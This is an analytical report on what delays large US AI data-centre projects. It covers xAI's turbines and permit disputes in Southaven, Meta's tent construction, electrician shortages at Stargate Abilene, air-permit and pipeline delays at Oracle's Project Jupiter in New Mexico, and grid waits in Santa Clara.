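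None of this stopped the turbines. The state regulator said that it wasn't a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it. In November the state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

xAI has begun to switch off the temporary turbines, starting with 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). It plans to remove all 69 by July 2027 as the permanent plant takes over. That plant is behind schedule, so the regulator has let some temporary turbines run for five months beyond the usual limit of 12. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports the delay without linking it to the lawsuit.

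The Southaven dispute doesn't seem to have delayed xAI as of the end of November 2026. IT power at Colossus 2 almost quadrupled between January and June, while the NAACP prepared its case and then sued. An order to shut down the turbines could still cause delays, because the site relies heavily on them.

xAI probably saved months by ignoring the permit question. The first cluster was running by 19 October 2025, and the state approved the permanent plant on 10 March 2026. Waiting for that approval would have delayed the opening by nearly five months, plus the time needed to install the turbines. The saving may be smaller, since a company that knew it needed a permit would have applied sooner.

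The possible fines are small compared with the value of those months. The NAACP is seeking up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. If a court treated each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the total would be a little over €1 billion. Anthropic alone pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Cleanview. Fines for all 69 turbines could be considerably higher, but waiting for a permit would still have been expensive.

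xAI seems to have taken a similar approach to water permits. Inspectors found in July 2026 that it had started work in Southaven, including at its next data centre, without the permits that control polluted runoff. The maximum fine is $25,000 a day. SpaceX told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. That is about 0.03% of the $20 billion the new data centre will cost.

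### Meta's tents

A Meta project was the fastest in SynMax's review of 2025. Crews began clearing land on 27 April, and the first structures were up eight weeks later, on 22 June. The same step took six months at DC01, the delayed building described earlier. Meta saved time by installing its chips in climate-controlled fabric tents with prefabricated power and cooling equipment, before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured.

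SynMax doesn't name the site, but it is most likely Prometheus, the New Albany campus, which GlobeSt says Meta turned over to AI in early 2025. Epoch AI's records for Prometheus start with 76 MW of IT power on 14 October 2025, which would be less than six months after land clearing. They show 339 MW by January 2026 and 493 MW by May. The match rests only on timing, though, and Meta had 11 projects in SynMax's review. SynMax also gives no date for when the chips in the tents started running, so the two sets of records can't be compared directly.

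If the site is Prometheus, Meta already had a campus there when crews cleared the new plot, because it had begun an ordinary data centre in 2017. A developer starting with an empty field would have taken much longer.

Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, more than any other data centre it tracked at the time.

Meta's other projects were much less unusual. SynMax found that the average build time across all 11 was longer than the industry's, though it doesn't say by how much. It concludes that the method of construction matters more than the company. That seems right, but Meta had plenty of money and still didn't use the faster method everywhere, which may be partly because of risk. SynMax leaves the tents out of its median build time because of their specialised use and higher operational risk.

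### What other developers can copy

Tents are probably the easiest shortcut to copy. Any developer with land, permits and power could use them, and they remove most of the wait for a building shell. They don't help a project that is waiting for electricity.

Old factories can save more time, but their supply is limited. OpenAI's Stargate programme is using a former Foxconn factory in Lordstown, Ohio, that already has a substation. Epoch AI expects the site to reach no more than 0.3 GW, and Lordstown has banned future data centres. A company can bring its first few hundred megawatts online quickly in an empty factory, as happened in Memphis. Gigawatt campuses will mostly need new buildings, and even Colossus 2 needs one that isn't ready yet.

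Renting turbines is harder to copy at scale. xAI has reserved about 1,140 MW from one supplier, Solaris, or 67% of its order book. Other developers can rent from other suppliers, but not all at once. Quartz cites waits of up to seven years for new gas turbines. To add the 27 GW that AI 2027's figures imply for the United States in 2027, companies would need about 22 sites with as much power as Colossus 2 had in June 2026, and rental fleets could supply a few of them.

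Running turbines without a permit depends on the local authorities. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in writing that it needed no permit, and the federal government then defended the company in court. A developer in a stricter state would have neither advantage. Even in Mississippi, the next company to get such a letter will know that a federal judge has refused to follow xAI's. The question isn't settled, because on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

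## Abilene: electricians and other skilled trades

Developers can save months by using an empty factory and renting turbines, but they still need workers to wire the building. The Stargate campus in Abilene, West Texas, is an unusually well-documented example of how a builder finds enough of them. Stargate is a programme of AI data centres that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in January 2025. The developer Crusoe is building the Abilene campus, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

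### The schedule

The design team first met in March 2024, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, and crews began clearing land at the end of May. Crusoe had planned two buildings, but six months into the project it asked for eight. Crusoe (2025) expected the first two to have power in the first half of 2025 and the other six in mid-2026. The last two columns below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

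| Buildings | Construction began | Crusoe's target for power | Operational | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2024 | First half of 2025 | September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | June 2024 | First half of 2025 | December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3–4 | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | May 2026 (estimate) | 412 MW |
| 5–6 | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7–8 | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW |

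The date for Buildings 5 and 6 is fairly firm, because Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. For the last pair, Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take seven months, as Building 3 had from a similar stage.

On these dates, Building 2 opened about six months late and the last two buildings about four months late. Part of the gap depends on what counts as open, since a building has power before all its computers are running, and Crusoe (2026) says it energised the first two buildings in under a year. But the target for the whole campus did move. When Crusoe announced another project in Abilene in March 2026, Converge Digest gave the end of the year as the target for the original eight buildings.

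This is still fast. The last buildings took about 20 months, as long as a single 50 MW building normally takes, and when they were finished the campus could draw about a gigawatt.

### The workforce

Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers on the site in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). ENR reports 2,785 in late July. By September, more than 6,400 worked there every day, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025). That was well above the peak of nearly 5,000 that Crusoe had forecast in May.

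The true peak may be higher still. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Oracle executive Souders (2026) reports "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date" and nearly 20 million hours of work by June 2026. It isn't clear whether 9,000 people were ever there at once. In *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, Chow (2026) also cites Oracle, but for a total of about 8,000 people who had worked on the campus. The September figure is the safest to use.

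Rosendin Electric, the main electrical contractor, had more than 1,200 people at Abilene in July 2025 and thought it might need 1,600. It recruited from California to Maine. Its general superintendent, Thomas Stemmerman, told ENR that the company hadn't yet struggled to fill its crews. He said this before the total workforce more than doubled, so his remark is good evidence about the first two buildings but weaker evidence about the other six.

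### Pay and housing

Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm in Abilene, can afford to pay $20 an hour. He told The Texas Tribune that the data centre pays $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance for food and lodging.

Overtime makes the pay gap much wider than the difference in hourly rates. An electrician at the campus told Chow that he worked 60-hour weeks. With the usual time and a half after 40 hours, that comes to $2,450 a week before the per diem, compared with $800 for a 40-hour week at $20. A local master electrician described a similar gap to CNBC in November 2026, saying that data-centre jobs pay at least three times what he can offer, according to Under30CEO's summary of the interview.

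Pay of $35 an hour isn't especially high by national standards. The median electrician earned $62,350 a year, or about $30 an hour, in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit reported by Scripps News. The gap is wider in Abilene, probably because local pay was already low, so pay there is a poor guide to what the same crews would cost near Dallas or in northern Virginia.

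Recruits from other states also need housing. The average rent in Abilene reached almost $2,600 a month in summer 2026, nearly 50% more than a year earlier, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). That is about one week's gross pay for someone working 60 hours a week at the data centre and more than three weeks' for someone earning $20 an hour. One tenant lost his house when the landlord decided to let it on Airbnb for $7,000 a month. A case worker at a homeless shelter said that some of the people asking him for help with housing worked at the data centre.

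Other builders house their own crews. The Butler Eagle reports that Target Hospitality, a mobile housing specialist, is building worker camps in Texas and Nevada. In EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*, a former chief executive of Rosendin recommends such camps or trailer parks for workers. His recommendation makes sense because about two-thirds of the data centres planned or under construction are in rural areas, where few electricians live within commuting distance.

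### What happened to local builders

Gene Lantrip, who builds houses in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that each one now takes two months longer than before the data centres came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead men and several helpers to the campus. Wristen lost five workers, some of whom he had employed for years. An electrician in the CNBC report said that another local company lost 42 in a single day.

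The two months are one builder's estimate. Housing demand in the city was also very high, so Lantrip's remaining subcontractors may have had more work as well as fewer people. But his account makes sense: the local shortage delayed housebuilding because the data centre was able to hire.

### Why electricians are hard to replace

Electrical subcontractors receive between 45% and 70% of a data centre's construction budget, according to the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). The union has an interest in a high number, and the money presumably pays for cable and equipment as well as wages, so most of the workers aren't necessarily electricians. At Abilene, Rosendin, an electrical contractor, supplied 43% of the people on site in July 2025, still a very large share for one contractor.

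Electricians traditionally train through a four-year apprenticeship, and most states then require a licence. Someone who started when AI 2027 came out, in April 2025, would qualify in the spring of 2029. Apprentices do useful work long before that, but a qualified electrician has to supervise them.

An electrician's licence from one state is not automatically valid in another. In November 2025 Texas made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer theirs. An IBEW official in Austin said in April 2026 that it was too early to see the effect. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, so Rosendin's 1,600 would be a little over 2% of that total.

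Many electricians are also close to retirement, though the figures vary widely. The Texas Tribune reports that about 20,000 leave the trade each year and that one in three is between 50 and 70. IBEW Local 3, a New York branch of the union, says 10,000 leave and only 7,000 join. That would mean the trade is shrinking, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 9% growth between 2024 and 2034. IBEW Local 3 also describes the official ten-year growth forecast as a yearly rate, so its figures may be unreliable.

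The Bureau expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year but a net gain of only 77,400 jobs over the decade. About nine openings in ten therefore replace someone who has retired or changed occupation. Employers have to train many people just to keep the number of electricians constant.

### What the national figures can show

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association, and the training body NCCER survey construction firms every year. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, more than any other cause.

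This is decent evidence that contractors find it hard to hire, but much weaker evidence about data centres. The 42% covers every kind of project, including schools and roads, and only 28% of the firms had worked on a data centre in the past year. Those firms named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty, but that doesn't necessarily mean their projects were late.

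Comparisons within the survey also weaken the case for an unusual shortage of electricians. Firms reported almost as much trouble finding mechanics (79%) and concrete workers (76%). The share of firms with projects delayed by worker shortages fell from 45% the year before, even though data-centre construction was booming.

The sample also has problems. AGC (2026) surveyed its own members, and firms that struggle to hire may have been more likely to respond. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) notes that only about half a dozen Georgia firms took part, although the state had more data-centre construction under way than any other in June 2026.

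Another trade association, Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), estimates that the construction industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Its model converts forecast growth in construction spending into jobs, at about 3,450 for each extra $1 billion, and then adjusts for retirements, unemployment and current vacancies (Construction Executive, *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, 2026).

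ABC's figure of 349,000 workers covers every trade and every kind of building. ABC expected very little growth in total construction spending, so most of the need comes from retirements, and its estimates for recent years were higher. The figure is therefore not a measure of how much the AI boom has strained the labour supply, though people often cite it as one.

Official employment data are more reliable but come out slowly. O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* lists the latest full count, 818,700 electricians in the United States in 2024, before most of the Abilene campus existed. This count is recent enough to compare with the number of electricians data centres need.

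### How many electricians a gigawatt needs

The Abilene headcounts give a rough estimate of electrical workers per gigawatt. Rosendin forecast 1,600 people for the 1.2 GW campus, or about 1,300 per gigawatt. That is probably too low, because the total workforce grew well past the forecast. If electrical workers were still 43% of the 6,400 people there in September 2025, there were about 2,750 of them, or 2,300 per gigawatt.

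The table assumes that each crew spends a year on its share of a gigawatt and then moves to the next site. The first row uses Goldman Sachs' figure for the capacity the United States added in 2025, and the last uses the amount that AI 2027's figures imply the country will add in 2027.

| Capacity added in a year | Electricians needed | Share of all American electricians |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 GW | 11,000–19,000 | 1.4–2.4% |
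| 20 GW | 27,000–46,000 | 3.3–5.6% |
| 27 GW | 36,000–62,000 | 4.4–7.6% |

Hours of work are a check on the one-year assumption. If 43% of Abilene's 20 million hours were electrical, that is 8.6 million hours, or about 7.2 million per gigawatt. At 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, one person works 3,000 hours, so a gigawatt needs 2,400 people for a year, very close to the higher estimate. With 40-hour weeks it would need 3,600, and building 20 GW a year would take 72,000 electricians, or almost 9% of the total.

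Crews were still fitting out four of the buildings when Oracle counted the hours, so the final total must be higher. The estimate also leaves out electricians who work in factories or for the utility. On the other hand, not everyone on Rosendin's payroll is an electrician, and other campuses may need fewer people. Vantage, another developer, expects its 1.4 GW campus in nearby Shackelford County to employ more than 5,000 people, including those who will run it, according to Construction Owners. That is about 3,600 per gigawatt across all trades, compared with 5,300 at Abilene.

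On the higher headcount estimate, going from 8.5 to 20 GW a year would take about 26,000 more electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a net gain of fewer than 8,000 a year. New entrants alone can't fill the gap in time for 2027, so most of the extra labour would have to come from electricians leaving other jobs or working longer hours.

### Ways round the shortage

Developers can afford to pay people to move. An extra $35 an hour for the 8.6 million hours of electrical work at Abilene would cost about $300 million, or about 1% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole campus, including its chips. A homebuilder would find it much harder to absorb a doubling of electricians' wages.

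Workers are also available to hire. In the AGC survey, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% in the past year, and 55% had at least one project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back in the past six months. Workers also seem willing to travel. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the 2,700 construction workers at Project Jupiter, a campus Oracle is developing in New Mexico, live in the state. More than 600 workers joined in July 2026.

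This is a strong argument against the idea that a shortage of electricians puts a fixed limit on data-centre construction. The argument is weaker for experienced supervisors, who have to know the work before they arrive. Rosendin committed 180 of them to Abilene. In the AGC survey, 75% of firms with openings for superintendents found those openings hard to fill.

Longer hours are the quickest source of extra labour, but they also carry risks. A 60-hour week provides 50% more working hours than a 40-hour one. Three workers at Abilene suffered leg fractures in 2025, and after one of those accidents a subcontractor told the federal safety regulator that its employees had been in a rush. Oracle says the site's injury rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry's, but it declined to give Chow the supporting data.

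Abilene relied heavily on prefabrication. The contractors enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks with 672 factory-made panels in only four designs. Rosendin assembled whatever it could in standard modules, including the racks that hold underground cables. The campus still took 20 million hours of work on site. The estimates per gigawatt above therefore already account for much of what prefabrication can save, although other builders may take it further.

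The contractors also used some of those savings to build faster. They had several crews working in different data halls at once, each moving ahead to the next free hall when it finished. DPR Construction, the lead contractor, told ENR that this increased the number of workers it needed. But expanding from two buildings to eight helped, because the same crews could stay on and repeat work they already knew.

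Technology companies are also paying for shorter training. Meta runs a four-week course, according to Business Report's summary of a New York Times article, and is funding a $115 million training academy with ABC. Unions argue that a four-year apprenticeship produces a more rounded worker. They have an interest in saying so, but a four-week course clearly can't replace an apprenticeship. Oracle says licensed professionals do all the electrical work at Abilene that legally requires a licence.

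A short course can still train helpers to carry materials and pull cable, which frees qualified electricians for the rest of the work. But Wristen, who now hires teenagers straight from high school, says he loses time and money to a new recruit's mistakes for four or five months. Boyd Worsham, who runs NCCER, told Hansen that people who have never set foot on a construction site are starting on the biggest projects in the country, and that of course they find it overwhelming.

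Short courses therefore work best where there are already enough experienced people to supervise beginners. They could add useful workers by 2027, but the number of fully trained electricians that year depends mostly on how many people started an apprenticeship in 2023.

### Has a shortage of workers delayed a data centre?

Abilene's last buildings opened months after their target, but the construction dates suggest that any shortage of electricians was mild. A serious shortage would have slowed fit-out and commissioning, which take 10 to 19 months in the conventional schedule. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reports that crews finished the frame of the eighth building in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the building was running a year later, so these stages went at a normal pace or better.

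The one delay that the contractors have described in detail was instead caused by an equipment swap, which could have set them back 154 days. They reduced this to 28 days by reorganising the work between them, with the help of 84 office staff.

There is one complaint of understaffing at the second Stargate site in Abilene, which other contractors are building. A truck driver injured there in March 2026 is suing two of those contractors and says another worker told him the site was short of people. His claim concerns safety, not the opening date.

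Goldman Sachs lists labour among the most common causes of delay, and the AGC survey supports this, but neither names a data centre that opened late because its builder couldn't find workers. The lack of a named example is weak evidence against such delays, because many workers and contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, and a developer who expects to be short of electricians may plan a later opening, which nobody would record as a delay. Shortages can also show up as higher wages or longer working weeks, both of which Abilene had.

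The area will soon need far more electricians. Crusoe wants the first building of its next campus there, a 900 MW project for Microsoft, to have power by mid-2027. Vantage's 1.4 GW campus and the second Stargate site will be hiring from the same region. Rosendin filled its crews in 2025 partly by recruiting nationwide, which will get harder if dozens of other sites are doing the same.

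## Project Jupiter, New Mexico: air permits and a gas pipeline

Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, seems to have found enough workers. More than 4,000 were on site in mid-October 2026, when the buildings were nearly finished, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). But the buildings had no electricity. Work on the power plant hadn't started because the state had not granted an air permit, and the plant's gas pipeline hadn't been built.

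The campus is part of Stargate, and Oracle will run its computers for OpenAI. The developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). They planned to generate the power on site, so the whole campus depends on one plant and its fuel supply.

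When county commissioners approved bonds for the project in September 2025, the developers indicated that the plant would produce 700 to 900 MW. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reported that the permit applications listed more than 2.8 GW. The developers publicly scheduled construction to start in late 2025 and the campus to be operating by the end of 2026.

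### Staying under 250 tons

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, divides new plants into major and minor sources. A gas plant of this kind is generally a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The owner of a major source must install the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on local air, and the regulator can take a year to decide on the permit. Minor sources go through a simpler state process. Greenhouse gas emissions alone can't make a plant a major source, so a minor source can still emit millions of tons of carbon dioxide.

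Regulators judge a plant by how much it could emit if it ran at full capacity all year, unless its permit sets a lower, enforceable limit. Developers who want the simpler process therefore ask for a limit just below 250 tons.

Jupiter's developers applied for separate air permits for an East and a West gas plant, with NOx limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year. The New Mexico Environment Department received both applications on 17 November 2025, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who reviewed the state and federal filings. Counted as a single source, the two plants would have had a combined limit of almost twice the threshold.

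In December the department ruled both applications incomplete. It calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and it doubted that anyone could enforce limits so close to the threshold. Maslyn Locke, a lawyer for local residents, told Source NM (2025) that the plant could comply with such a limit only if everything went perfectly.

The department accepted the applications as complete on 22 January 2026 and aimed to decide by 22 April. On 23 March it ordered a public hearing and moved the decision to 21 July, citing both the roughly 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend the filings. The developers also hadn't secured their turbines. The West application listed 34 turbines of two models, with the mix depending on what was available to buy.

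On 27 April Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, far below the threshold. Oracle's Julia Robin acknowledged in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026) that residents were asking how they could believe a company whose story had changed, and called it a fair question.

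Staying below the threshold doesn't appear to have saved any time. If the developers had filed a complete major-source application in January 2026, the state would have had until January 2027 to decide. By November 2026 they had neither a permit nor a hearing date. (A major-source application could also have run late, and xAI got its turbines in Memphis running by not waiting for a permit at all.)

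### Half a mile of state land

Fuel cells need gas, and the campus had no pipeline big enough to supply it. In September 2025 Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary, signed an agreement with the pipeline company Transwestern for gas starting on 15 August 2026. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a 17.77-mile pipeline that would cost about $60.2 million, or about 0.04% of the cost of the $165 billion campus.

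Interstate gas pipelines need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Transwestern applied on 29 January 2026 under its blanket certificate, a standing permission for smaller projects. If nobody protested by 13 April, the pipeline would have approval the next day. But anyone can protest, including FERC's own staff, and the project goes to the full commission if a protest is still unresolved 30 days later. Transwestern wanted to start work on 15 April and finish in four months, according to Source NM's *Texas energy company seeks federal approval for pipeline through New Mexico* (2026).

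The first setback came on 20 March, when the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. Just over half a mile of the route, about 3%, was on that land. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again on 15 July. Stan reports that she saw no significant benefit for state lands and an "extreme" burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources.

The second was a missing finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would affect no historic sites. FERC's staff protested on 13 April because Transwestern had not supplied it. The preservation office received the review request only on 14 April, according to Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026), and had 30 days to respond. That period ended on 14 May, one day after the deadline for resolving the protest.

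Oracle and Transwestern asked FERC for more time, but FERC did not grant it. On 15 May FERC opened a full review under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act and told Transwestern to analyse routes that avoided state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no such route was viable.

The missing document was an avoidable mistake, but it may not have changed the outcome. The Sierra Club and two other environmental groups had also protested, and Transwestern would have had to get them to withdraw within the same 30 days.

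If FERC approves the project, Transwestern could cross the half mile despite the state's refusal. A company with a section 7 certificate can go to court to take the land it needs, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in a case about a pipeline in New Jersey, that this includes land owned by a state.

### When federal environmental review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act covers decisions by federal agencies. A company that builds a data centre on private land, with its own money and state permits, usually doesn't need a federal environmental review. It may need one if the project uses federal land or funding, or requires certain federal permits. The law applies to Jupiter's pipeline both because FERC has to approve it and because most of the route crosses federal land managed by the Bureau of Land Management.

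The agency normally starts with an environmental assessment. If the assessment shows no significant effect, the agency publishes that finding and the environmental review ends. Otherwise, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, which is longer and can take years.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the shorter form of environmental review, an environmental assessment. Its *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) scheduled the assessment for 4 September, 16 weeks after the full review opened, and set a 3 December deadline for other federal agencies' decisions. FERC's staff concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*.

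New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected on 5 October that the assessment left out the data centre. Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026) reports that he compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its tailpipe emissions. FERC would find it very hard to call the effects insignificant if it counted the power plant's emissions. Twelve other states, led by West Virginia, replied that the campus and its power plant are outside FERC's authority.

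The twelve states probably have the stronger legal case. In *Seven County*, a 2025 ruling about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one it is approving. Torrez's best answer is that the pipeline and the campus aren't separate projects, since the pipeline has no other customer and the campus can't run without it. A court might accept that, but in the same ruling the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend.

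### From June to November 2026

The pipeline's opening date slipped first. On 14 August Transwestern told FERC that it now expected to start service on 1 February 2027.

The air permit then fell further behind schedule. The state set a hearing on the fuel cells for 19 October and later brought it forward to 14 September. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the process to consider petitions from two environmental groups, one of which argued that the hearing was premature while the pipeline lacked approval. The hearing officer also stepped down after opponents accused him of bias, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). The court rejected both petitions on 17 September, after the hearing date had passed, and the new hearing officer chose 7 December. The pause and the change of officer had delayed the hearing by 12 weeks.

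In October the state released emails about new modelling, requested by its staff, that showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the developers had forecast. Opponents also complained that Bloom's emissions figures came from a test of one 65-kilowatt cell, with the results multiplied by 37,800.

Oracle responded on 15 October with a plan to cut the plant's emissions by 35%. Greenhouse gases would fall from about 8.8 to 5.7 million tons a year, according to Source NM's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The cut seems to come from using fewer cells rather than cleaner ones. The developers would still install 2,462 MW of cells but use only 1,600 MW, which is 35% less. A campus without a full grid connection needs spare units, which could explain the extra 862 MW. But as with the turbines, the state has to decide whether it can enforce a limit well below what the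 plant could emit.

The department was due to decide by 23 November. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which is developing the power plant, waived that deadline rather than risk a refusal, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. On 3 November, Yucca and the department jointly asked to cancel the December hearing. The department told KRWG that it couldn't estimate how long its review would take (*State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

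The delay pushes the decision into the term of a new governor, Deb Haaland. She has said she will sign an order on her first day pausing the development of large data centres while the legislature writes rules for them. It isn't clear whether the order would stop a campus already under construction, but she will also influence who runs the department that decides on the permit.

### 2027 or 2029

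On an earnings call on 10 June, Oracle said it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved their forecast for first power to 2029 because they saw no way to avoid the full pipeline review. Neither date looks right given the evidence since then.

The Green Chile pipeline has moved faster than a 2029 forecast would suggest. FERC finished its assessment within months, and Transwestern needs only about four months for construction. Transwestern had to start by about 1 October 2026 to open the pipeline on 1 February 2027, but it didn't. BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* doesn't include Green Chile among the five projects approved in November. If FERC approved it in mid-December and Transwestern could start at once, gas could arrive in mid-April 2027. A court case over the half mile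 of state land would delay it further.

The air permit now looks like the longer wait. The earlier timetable had ten weeks between the September hearing and the November decision. With the same gap, a mid-January hearing would lead to a decision in late March. Oracle's guidance put delivery one to seven months after the November deadline, so a late-March permit suggests delivery between late April and late October 2027.

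That case is optimistic because it assumes a prompt hearing, a favourable decision and no pause from the new governor. Delivery in late 2027 or during 2028 seems more likely than either forecast. Delivery would probably slip to 2029 only if something else went wrong, such as a refusal that forced the developers to apply again. Oracle could shorten the wait by getting electricity from the local utility, El Paso Electric, but in October the developers were still negotiating with it, and only for backup power.

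The plant would supply 1.6 GW, about 6% of the power capacity that AI 2027's figures imply the United States will add for AI in 2027. A year's delay at Jupiter alone would therefore not disrupt the scenario, but similar delays at several campuses of this size would. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely slows a well-funded project already under construction. Jupiter was also unusually exposed to delay because it needed both a very large power plant and a new pipeline to feed it.

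### What federal reform can reach

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW, and for the power lines and pipelines that serve them. It tells agencies to exempt more kinds of work from environmental review, to offer federal land for data centres, and to revise pollution rules that slow them down. An executive order can direct only federal agencies, though, and New Mexico controls two of the four approvals that have mattered most at Jupiter:

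| Approval | Who decides | Position in November 2026 | What federal reform can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit for the power plant | State environment department | No hearing date | Change the federal rules that states work within |
| Half a mile of state land | State land commissioner | Refused twice | Override the refusal through a FERC certificate |
| 16 miles of federal land | Bureau of Land Management | Granted in May | Shorten the review, as it did here |
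| The pipeline itself | FERC | Full review | Shorten or narrow the review |

The third row has the best evidence of time saved. The Bureau of Land Management says it cut its environmental review from a year to 14 days, using emergency powers the Interior Department adopted in 2025, according to Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks 'Green Chile' pipeline construction review* (2026). The year is the agency's own estimate for the normal process. Even so, the saving was large, and without it the review of federal land might still be delaying the pipeline in 2027. So far it has not brought the pipeline's opening closer, because Transwestern still can't build without FERC's approval.

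In May 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Revisions to the Blanket Certificate Program* proposed letting companies build larger and more expensive pipelines without a case-specific order. Green Chile was already small enough for the blanket route and lost it because of the protests, so higher limits alone would not have helped. In October FERC also proposed to stop routinely asking for air-pollution modelling for compressor stations and liquefied gas plants, according to Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas*. That wouldn't affect the modelling that has caused problems for Jupiter, because the state requested it for its own permit.

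The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in September 2025 that it planned to let developers build more of a site before they have an air permit. At Jupiter, the data-centre buildings could already go ahead because they don't need the power plant's air permit. A rule that let crews lay the plant's foundations early might save some months, but the developer would lose more if the state refused the permit. The rule might not apply in New Mexico, because states run their own programmes for minor sources.

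Congress could do more, since it can rewrite the Clean Air Act and the National Environmental Policy Act. Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) uses Jupiter to test a bill now before Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. A law that narrowed federal reviews could protect the pipeline from a challenge like Torrez's. It would help little with the air permit unless it also limited what a state can ask for or how long the state can take. Even a strict deadline might not have produced a permit in 2026, because the developers had a deadline of 23 November and chose to give it up.

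## Santa Clara and Texas: waiting for a grid connection

Project Jupiter's buildings have no electricity because the developers chose to rely on their own power plant. Two data centres in Santa Clara, California, are without power for a more common reason, which is that the local utility can't supply them yet. Santa Clara is Nvidia's home town, which probably helped make them well-known examples.

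Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centres, applied in 2019 to build one of them, the four-storey SJC37. Stack Infrastructure, one of Jupiter's developers, sought planning approval for the other in 2021. Each has a planned IT power of 48 MW. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* that both were vacant in November 2025 while the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, worked on a $450 million upgrade. The utility expects to finish it in 2028.

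Neither building is simply a finished data centre that lacks only power. SJC37 has no equipment inside, according to GovTech. Digital Realty spends 20% to 25% of a project's construction budget on the shell. At the company's average of $13.3 million per megawatt, that is roughly $130 million to $160 million out of $640 million, though building in Silicon Valley costs more. Fit-out and commissioning normally take another 10 to 19 months. Stack's building has data halls, and its brochure offered 12 MW for immediate lease. If the brochure was accurate, a quarter of the building's capacity may have been unused because it had no tenant rather than because it had no power.

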